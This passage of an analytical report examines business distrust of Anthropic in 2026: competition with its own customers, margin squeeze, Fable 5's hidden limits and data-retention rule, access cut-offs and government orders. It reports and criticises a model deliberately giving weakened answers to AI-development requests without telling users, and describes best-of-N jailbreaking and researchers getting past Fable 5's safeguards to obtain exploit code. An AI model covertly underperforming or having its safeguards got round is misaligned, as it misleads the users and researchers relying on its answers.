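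A famous company can enlarge a market by entering it, and Stevenson had seen this happen when ChatGPT came out. But demonstrations don't always lead to sales, and a chief executive has reason to sound confident when facing a new competitor. His figures also date from the winter, before Anthropic's May launch put Claude inside Word, where Spellbook had its main advantage.

By November, Spellbook had a guide on its website called *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*. In it, Pajkovic (2026) wrote that lawyers might choose Claude because it now edits Word documents with tracked changes and because a seat costs a fraction of the price of an enterprise legal AI product. Pajkovic also listed Claude's gaps, including its lack of market benchmark data, as one would expect from a competitor. The admission about price is stronger evidence because it goes against Spellbook's interest.

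According to Sacra, Forbes reported the same month that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market. Spellbook is named, unlike the founders in the Journal's report. The timing suggests that competition played a part, but price may have too. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

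Switching to OpenAI is also an odd way to avoid a supplier that competes with legal software companies. On September 17, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal work, along with 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal vendors (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*). Spellbook may have switched before then, but OpenAI already had its own coding product, Codex, and had shown that it was willing to compete with its customers. A company that mainly wanted to avoid that risk would have done better with an open-weight model. Spellbook's choice makes more sense if it wanted to give a competitor less business, get better terms, or avoid depending on one supplier.

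Another founder, Liu, wrote at length about Anthropic's hypocrisy in *Claude was the nice guy of AI* and described a bank's technology chief who was "terrified" that Claude would "devour all of us". But he said his own startup had moved some work away from Claude mainly because customers complained that its agents had become slow and inconsistent. It added GPT and Gemini, which are both closed models. If Liu had written only about trust, his company would have seemed to be leaving on principle.

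### How a supplier can undercut its customer

Anthropic has several advantages over an application company that buys Claude. It can see which kinds of customer are spending more, so it learns early which products people want. In 2025 it could tell from its invoices to Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone that coding tools were a good business. Anthropic also sets the price its customer pays for tokens, while its own product only has to cover the cost of running the model. It can also bundle new products with existing subscriptions. Subscribers to Claude's paid plans got Claude Design at no extra charge, up to their usual limits, whereas a separate design company has to persuade them to pay for another product.

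Suppose an application company charges $20 a month for a seat, and the user consumes tokens that cost $15 at the supplier's list price. Serving those tokens costs the supplier $6. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's accounts. The application company keeps $5, a gross margin of 25%, and has to pay its engineers and salespeople out of that. If the supplier sells the same seat itself, it keeps $14, a margin of 70%. The difference grows in importance when the supplier cuts its price:

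| Monthly price of a seat | Left for the application company after $15 of tokens | Left for the supplier after $6 of serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5 | $14 |
| $15 | $0 | $9 |
| $12 | −$3 | $6 |

At $12, the supplier still makes money on each seat, but the application company loses $3. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. It happens when a company sells an input to businesses it also competes with, and leaves too little room between the input's price and the price of its own product for an equally efficient buyer to survive.

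However, undercutting a loyal customer is less profitable for the supplier than costs alone suggest, because the supplier already earns $9 on every seat the application company sells. It collects $15 for tokens that cost it $6. If it wins that user for its own product at $20, it earns $14, only $5 more. At $15 it gains nothing, and at $12 it earns $3 less than it did before.

This restraint disappears once the supplier expects the application company to move to another model. The supplier will soon stop earning its $9 anyway, so any price above $6 is better than nothing. It might also accept less money for a while to gain a direct relationship with users, or to sell them other products later. But the $6 excludes the cost of training the model, which the supplier also has to recover, so it can't price every product near its serving cost for long.

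Suppose the application company switches to an open-weight model and its tokens cost $3 per seat. It keeps $17 per seat at the old price and still makes $9 at $12. The switch saves money and ends the supplier's power to squeeze the company's margin. Moving to another closed model gives weaker protection because the new supplier could squeeze the margin too, but having two suppliers limits how much either can charge.

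### Evidence from Amazon and Android

Economists have studied similar conflicts on older platforms. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) identified products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon and found that ten months later Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. Amazon tended to choose popular, well-rated products and avoid those that required a lot of work from sellers. Its entry increased demand for the products and lowered shipping costs, but discouraged the affected sellers from growing on the site.

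Results from Android apps are more mixed. Foerderer and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, used Google's launch of Google Photos in 2015 as a natural experiment. In a random sample of 6,620 apps, they compared photography apps with similar apps that Google Photos did not affect. The photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update, probably because Google had drawn users' attention to photography apps in general, which fits Stevenson's account of his demonstrations. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that as the threat of entry from Google grew, Android developers innovated less on the affected apps, raised those apps' prices and moved their effort to other apps.

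Together, the studies suggest that a platform owner enters markets where its partners have already succeeded, and that consumers often benefit even when those partners lose. Anthropic's entry into coding, the largest use of its models, fits the Amazon pattern. So does Stevenson's bet that Anthropic will avoid features that need extensive specialised legal work.

Anthropic differs from Amazon and Google in other ways, not all of which favour it. Amazon controls a seller's access to shoppers, and Google controls much of a developer's access to Android users, but Figma's users can reach it without Claude. An application company can also replace its supplier, as Spellbook did, more easily than a seller can replace Amazon's customers. But Anthropic supplies the most expensive part of its competitor's product, while an independent seller on Amazon usually buys its stock from somebody else. This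 makes a margin squeeze a greater danger for AI companies than for most app developers, whose apps cost little to run for each extra user.

The Decoder compared Anthropic's behavior with that of Microsoft and Google, which favoured their own applications and drove out partners. Courts later found both companies to be illegal monopolies, but those cases depended on market dominance. Anthropic has strong competitors in OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs, and has customers that already buy from several of them, so it is harder to argue that its customers cannot switch.

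### What the contract allows

Anthropic can compete with its customers, but in 2025 its Commercial Terms of Service barred them from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing AI models. OpenAI's terms at the time also prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

The rule still allows an application company to have its own model. Cursor and Harvey both built theirs on Moonshot's Kimi, and Anthropic's terms did not prevent customers from training such models on their own documents or their users' edits. But Claude's past answers are often the most convenient training data. Under the 2025 terms, a company that had paid for Claude to review a million contracts owned the reviews but could not use them to train a replacement for Claude. A company that expects to leave therefore has to collect other data while it is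 still a customer.

The words "competing product or service" could apply much more broadly. When Anthropic sold little besides a chatbot and an API, few of its customers competed with it. It now sells tools for coding, design, legal work, security and science, and under a literal reading of the clause, each new product could turn existing customers into competitors. Anthropic evidently doesn't read it that way, since it kept selling Claude to Cursor and invited Harvey into Claude for Legal. But a customer has to rely on Anthropic's restraint, which is uncomfortable if the two companies fall out.

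According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many customers were training rival models, but it means strict enforcement would cost Anthropic a noticeable amount of money.

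### Whether customer data guides new products

Some customers fear that Anthropic learns what to build from the work they send it. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, claimed on CNBC that businesses were "livid" because they believed the AI labs would take their intellectual property. Semafor noted that labs could also learn from the engineers they send to help large customers install their models, who return with detailed knowledge of how banks, retailers and manufacturers work.

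Anthropic has promised not to train on stored Fable and Mythos conversations, and its 2025 commercial terms ruled out training on business customers' content. But Anthropic could still notice which industries are buying more tokens, and its employees would still know what they learned in meetings with customers. For example, a product manager could decide to build a contract-review tool because law firms are spending more on Anthropic's models, without training a model on anybody's contracts.

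No evidence in the three cases shows that Anthropic used customers' confidential data. Public information was enough to suggest each product. Cursor was already a well-known success when Claude Code appeared, and Spellbook had sold AI contract review since 2022. Google released Stitch 2.0, its own AI design tool, four weeks before Claude Design. The prompt Valiukas found consisted of general design instructions that an experienced designer could have written without seeing Figma's plans. Krieger's seat on Figma's board is the most awkward fact because directors see confidential information. But nobody has shown that he passed any on, and Field praised his work there.

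Customers can't inspect how Anthropic chooses its products, so they can't be fully sure the fear is unfounded, but some buy anyway. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to send the labs all of their intellectual property to stay competitive, and that this is "very uncomfortable" when the lab might be trying to replace them. He added that he was not scared of Anthropic and was loving Fable 5.

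## Fable 5's hidden limits and data retention

Fable 5 gave AI developers a more direct reason to distrust Anthropic. When it launched on June 9, 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building AI, and Anthropic didn't tell users when this happened. With the launch, Anthropic also ended zero data retention for most businesses that wanted its most capable models. Anthropic stopped hiding the limit within days, but the initial secrecy was still among the complaints in the Journal's July report.

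### The limit on AI development

Anthropic disclosed the limit, though few users were likely to see it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the disclosure was a single paragraph in a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording. The limit covered work on the most capable large language models, such as building the software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading that training over many machines, or designing chips for it.

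Anthropic said it might modify the prompt before the model read it, apply a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small part of the model to make it worse at the task. In each case, Fable 5's answer would look normal to the user. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A user who saw these failures would probably have thought the model was simply bad at the task.

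Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier against companies willing to break those terms.

In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said it expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is an average over all customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. AI companies probably send much more traffic than the average customer, which would lower that share, but it would still be well above 0.03%.

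### The apology

Goldman reported that objections began within hours of the launch and that some came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would fail people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. That probably overstated the limit's reach, since Anthropic had aimed it at frontier language models. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not check whether the limit was the cause.

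Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the apology and a longer explanation from the company's developer account. According to that explanation, a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users who reword a request until one version gets through. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

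The explanation makes sense, but it means the limit worked partly because users didn't know when they had hit it. That would stop a rival from looking for a way around it, but also an honest user from discarding a bad answer.

After the change, Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. In the API, Anthropic blocked them by default and returned a reason, but developers could choose to have another Claude model answer instead. Willison welcomed the new openness but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives. Fable 5's other visible filters were already making some odd mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to Opus 4.8 that week.

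The hidden version can't have run for more than about three days, because a US export order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users from June 12 until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore can't have harmed many experiments. Researchers who were still angry in July were probably reacting to what Anthropic had been willing to do, and to the chance that it would do something similar again.

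### Safety or competition

Critics quickly suggested a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else to grow.

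Lambert asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. The difference made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its market position. When Anthropic adopted a visible classifier, he praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were competitive. He thought Anthropic's serious mistake was hiding the limits.

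Howard's point is hard for Anthropic to answer. Anthropic said it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, but its own researchers added to that pace by using the same underlying model in their work. The limit reduces risk only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers the limit slows down. Anthropic evidently believes it is, but a competitor has little reason to take its word for that.

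The sabotage theory has a problem too, because Anthropic published the policy and listed the methods, which a company trying to ruin its rivals' work in secret would hardly have done. Anthropic also let users fall back on Opus 4.8, itself a strong model. It probably had both motives, since the same restriction served both. Anthropic apologized only for the secrecy, so a startup that wanted Fable's help to train a competing frontier model was no better off afterwards, except that it now knew when it had been refused.

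### How a hidden limit spoils research

When a model refuses a task, researchers can count the refusal, leave the question out, or give the task to another model. But a weakened answer looks like any other answer, so researchers include it in their results.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 tasks, 30 of which involve building large AI models. At full strength, the model solves 80% of each kind. A hidden limit halves its success on those 30 tasks. The numbers are invented, but they show what the researcher would see:

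| | Full strength | Hidden limit | Visible refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 other tasks | 56 solved | 56 solved | 56 solved |
| 30 AI-building tasks | 24 solved | 12 solved | 30 refused |
| Result | 80% | 68% | 80% of the 70 tasks answered |

If a rival model scores 74%, the researcher who sees 68% will rank the two models in the wrong order. Running the test ten more times won't help, because repetition averages out random variation but not a limit that applies every time. If the refusals are visible, the researcher can compare the models on the 70 tasks both answered and report the refusals separately.

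Anthropic's results show how useful this information is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 20.9% of its attempts a safeguard stepped in and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If Opus had scored its usual 82.7% on those attempts and Fable had matched Mythos on the rest, the total would have been about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower, perhaps because the flagged tasks were harder or because a model does worse when it takes over halfway through. The final scores alone therefore understate Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on tasks that don't trigger the safeguards.

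The same problem affects experiments that use the model as a tool. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to write code to test an idea for training models more efficiently, and the new method performs worse than the old one. The idea or the code may be at fault, and normally the researcher would suspect an honest error and look for it. If the supplier may also have weakened the code on purpose, every negative result is harder to trust. According to Understanding AI, critics worried that the secrecy would hinder academic benchmarking and AI research in the public interest.

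A supplier can make a closed model worse even without a policy like Fable 5's hidden limit. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse. Anthropic fixed the specific problem with Fable 5 by making the limit visible, but users of a hosted model still depend on the supplier to tell them about changes.

### What open weights offer researchers

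Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. They can also record the numbers the model computes internally and change some of them to see what happens. Researchers with access to a model's weights ordinarily use steering vectors as a research tool, while Anthropic proposed to use them against some requests. Researchers can also retrain an open-weight model to test how a behavior arises or whether a safeguard survives.

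Lambert argued that people need AI they can trust, modify and control. He wrote that Anthropic's actions had united and motivated his peers who build open models. The chipmaker Nvidia had released its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, within the previous week.

However, the best open models still lagged behind the best closed ones on complex tasks, which matters if the research needs a very capable assistant. They also need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, just holding Kimi K3's weights would require 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut this to 18 chips, with some risk of making the model worse. Few university groups can spare even 18 chips for one model.

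A group can rent a large open model from an inference provider, but it usually gets only the text of the answers and has to trust the provider not to switch versions or compress the model further. Smaller models run on a single machine and are enough for many studies of how language models work. They are of little use for studying what the most capable models can do, so a safety researcher measuring Fable's ability to find software flaws has to test Fable itself.

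Goldman quotes critics objecting to the policy, but none saying they had switched to another model. Lambert came closest when he wrote that he could not trust Fable in his own field, building models. But he was already working on open models, so his case is weak evidence of how many Claude users left. Researchers also had good reasons to use open weights long before June 2026. Even if more papers used them after Fable 5's launch, it would be hard to separate the effect of the hidden limit from that of better and cheaper open models.

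### The 30-day storage rule

The data rule affected businesses that don't build AI. From June 9, organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, either with Anthropic or with the cloud companies that sell Claude, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they let their prompts and the model's answers be stored for 30 days. Forrester told buyers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode earlier agreements and applied on every platform.

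Anthropic did not change the terms for its other models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), an organisation could turn on storage in one workspace to use Fable and keep zero retention in the others. Consumer plans didn't change either, because Anthropic already stored those conversations. Anthropic automatically deletes business data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it.

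Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance that at least one will work. A safety system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern, which is obvious when all 300 are examined together. Anthropic also wanted to detect extortion campaigns and government espionage, which can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

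This is a good reason to keep data for a while, especially for a model that is unusually good at hacking, but it doesn't show that Anthropic must be the one to keep it. That distinction was important for customers who bought Claude through Amazon. Amazon's launch post, as quoted on Hacker News, warned that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary once they agreed to retention. Some of these customers had presumably chosen Amazon because it already held their data and they didn't want to send it anywhere else.

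### Microsoft and regulated firms

Within a day, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal teams reviewed the new rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relayed a Reuters report based on one in The Verge. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft was worried about employees sharing confidential information with the model and told them to use Microsoft's own alternatives. Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers at the time.

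Microsoft competes with Anthropic in coding tools, and its employees' prompts could contain product plans useful to Anthropic, so it had more at risk than most customers. But its pause for legal review applied to one model and was a normal response to a sudden change in terms, so it doesn't show that Microsoft had stopped trusting Claude in general.

Banks, hospitals and law firms might not be allowed to give Anthropic the data even if they trusted it completely. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that stored data. Letting another company hold sensitive data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Some rules also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so a review by Anthropic's staff could itself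 break them.

Anthropic's assurances partly addressed these concerns. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. This is less absolute than the spokesperson's statement to the Journal that employees could not see the conversations. Anthropic also wrote that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission "and never will".

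An outside customer can't easily verify either promise. Zero retention is safer because the customer has to take much less on trust. Anthropic can't lose data in a breach, hand it over under a court order or find a new use for it if it no longer has it. A company already worried about Anthropic copying its product could reasonably prefer that protection, even without evidence that Anthropic had misused stored data.

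Such a company could have avoided the rule without leaving Claude by using the cheaper Opus 5. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) listed only the Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 to 5.2, as subject to the rule. The rule can therefore explain why a business avoided Fable, but it can't on its own explain why one moved its work to Kimi or DeepSeek. That explanation also requires price or a broader distrust.

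### Storage under the customer's control

Anthropic softened the rule when it released Fable 5.1, about three months after Fable 5. *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the new model as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it would introduce in phases from the autumn. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse across many requests, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

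The new system makes the June rule look harsher than necessary, since Anthropic could apparently get most of the security benefit without holding the data. Anthropic may not have known how to do this in June. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, which suggests that they wanted Fable enough to negotiate for it. Cognition and Factory, two of the companies that praised the system in the announcement, sell AI coding agents that compete with Claude Code. However, Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and those that had left in June would not have been among them.

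Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work. On Amazon's cloud, this option lasts until December 31, 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. But a startup that builds applications on Fable and wants to offer its clients zero retention has to agree terms with Anthropic, which can change or withdraw the arrangement and may be selling those clients a competing product.

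## Access cut-offs and trust in closed providers

A company can use a closed model only while the provider is willing to sell it and the government allows the sale. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each moved to cut off a coding company because of its new or expected owner. Anthropic also made some uses of its subscriptions much more expensive, and the US government made Claude unavailable to customers who wanted to keep using it. All of these customers had reason to look for another model, even those with no reason to distrust Anthropic.

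### What a business can check

For a business, trusting a supplier mostly means being able to plan around it. A company that builds on a closed model needs continued access, a stable price and stable behaviour from the model. It also needs the provider to keep its data confidential and not to use the relationship to compete with it. A buyer can check part of each before signing:

| Part of trust | What a buyer can check | What it has to take on trust |
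|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Notice period, cancellation rights, past cut-offs | Whether a government will step in |
| Stable price | How long the contract fixes the price, and for which uses | The price at renewal |
| Stable behaviour | Results of the same tests, run regularly on the same version | Changes too rare or narrow for the tests to catch |
| Confidentiality | Storage period, access rules, outside audits | What staff do with what they learn |
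| No use of the relationship to compete | Existing products, any promises in the contract | Future products |

Fable 5's hidden limits damaged trust in the model's behaviour, its retention rule weakened confidentiality, and Claude Design made customers worry about competition from Anthropic. The cut-offs mostly concerned access and price.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf makes an AI code editor that competes with Claude Code. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for three Claude 3.x models. Windsurf said it got less than a week's notice, even though it had offered to keep paying and wanted to go on recommending Claude to its users (*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025, on the website of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf).

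Other suppliers could provide some Claude capacity, but not enough, so Windsurf removed direct access to the three models for users on free plans and trials. Those users could then use the models only with their own Anthropic API key. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make it a more attractive substitute.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

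The purchase never happened. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in July 2025 instead, and by July 16 Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. This supports Kaplan's explanation, because if Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor of Claude Code, it would have had the same reason to keep Windsurf cut off under its new owner. But Anthropic had still cut Windsurf's access because of a reported deal, and had given it almost no time to adjust.

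A year later, competitors were still using the Windsurf cut-off to criticize Anthropic. Constantin reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, spent July 2026 arguing that closed models give their providers immense leverage, citing Windsurf as an example. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, so Mensch benefits when buyers worry about that leverage.

OpenAI gave Cursor much more time, proposing 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. On August 28, 2026, it told SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, that it would end the contract and proposed November 12 as the last day of access. Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra, in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after Cursor's ownership changed.

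OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had not. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI had stronger grounds than Anthropic did with Windsurf, since the purchase was complete and the complaint was about past conduct. It also had a commercial motive, because SpaceX's Grok models compete with its own. Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor would lose access even though they had done nothing wrong.

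Cursor could cope with a cut-off better than Windsurf. Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Cursor had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July and already offered it on every plan. Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2.5.

OpenAI's notice came a month after the Journal's report on the backlash, so it can't have contributed to the complaints in that report. But it shows that a company like Spellbook, which reportedly moved spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, still had a supplier that might cut it off. The risk is greater for a startup that hopes to be acquired, because the buyer may compete with the startup's supplier.

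### The rule against third-party agents

A change in terms can also make a model too expensive for customers to keep using. In early 2026 many people were using Claude to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on the user's computer and connects a model to files, messages and other software. A Claude subscription costs a flat monthly fee, but an agent can work day and night. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

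Anthropic first changed a setting on its servers that stopped OpenClaw and several similar tools from working with subscriptions. It revised its terms in February, and later told subscribers that from April 4 their plans would no longer cover third-party agent software. They could still connect such tools to Claude but had to pay for that usage separately. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and the possibility of a refund, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026).

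These offers were small compared with the new bills. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who had been running the agent on a Max plan, and who admitted to being a demanding user, put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, while the most expensive Max plan cost $200 a month. The same rule made Telnyx rebuild its system around cheaper models.

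Anthropic said the tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems. This is plausible, because a flat fee works only if most subscribers use much less than their full allowance, and an agent that runs around the clock will use all of it. But the rule also favoured Anthropic's own products, since subscriptions still covered Claude Code. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed software and then locking out open source. He said he had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week.

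The rule then became hard to follow. Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit for automated use from June 15, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. The credit would run down at full API prices, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Anthropic paused the change about two hours after announcing that it had taken effect. Third-party apps still drew on subscription limits for the time being, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). But three weeks later, the developer Junaid found that the coding agent Pi still warned users that Anthropic would bill them per token (*Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, 2026).

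In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, but its *Legal and compliance* page bars third-party developers from sending requests through users' subscriptions on their behalf. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without prior notice.

This case damaged trust in Anthropic's prices and, to a lesser extent, revived the fear that it favours its own products. Anthropic was at fault, though anyone running a business on a plan meant for individuals was taking a risk. Cost and distrust are also harder to separate here than in the other cases, because a customer whose bill multiplies overnight has both a financial reason to leave and a reason to doubt the next price.

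### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

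The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An API request normally doesn't reveal who typed it. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each customer's employees and of the users of any product the customer had built Claude into.

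Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers lost their best Claude model but could fall back on Opus 4.8. The suspension still disrupted anyone who had already built Fable into a product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised companies to look for indirect connections to Fable, such as software that automatically adopts the newest model. Companies also had to check whether their client contracts and validation rules allowed a substitute.

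The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while trying to get its product back on sale, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests.

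On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

The order disrupted access to Fable 5 and also led to slight changes in its behaviour when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

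Most of the responsibility lies with the government, which gave no notice or detailed reasons. Anthropic's wider shutdown resulted from the order, and it is hard to see how the company could have complied more narrowly that evening. A customer might still conclude that Anthropic's most capable models are riskier to depend on than its others, because they attract this kind of government attention. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a lasting risk that the government could turn the models off again. Anthropic tried to reduce that risk by promising officials access to important new models before release.

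Moving to another American frontier lab would not have removed the risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. A company that started testing Kimi or DeepSeek in late June may have done so because it worried about the US government, even if it thought Anthropic had behaved well.

### The Pentagon and its contractors

Defence contractors had faced a government order three months earlier. Anthropic's terms for national-security customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by February 27, and it refused. These details come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

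On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said no Pentagon contractor, or partner of one, could do business with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two days earlier that this penalty is usually for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei.

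It was unclear how much contractors had to give up. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have barred an aircraft-parts maker from using Claude to write its marketing. Amodei said the formal notice that arrived on March 4 covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers also concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

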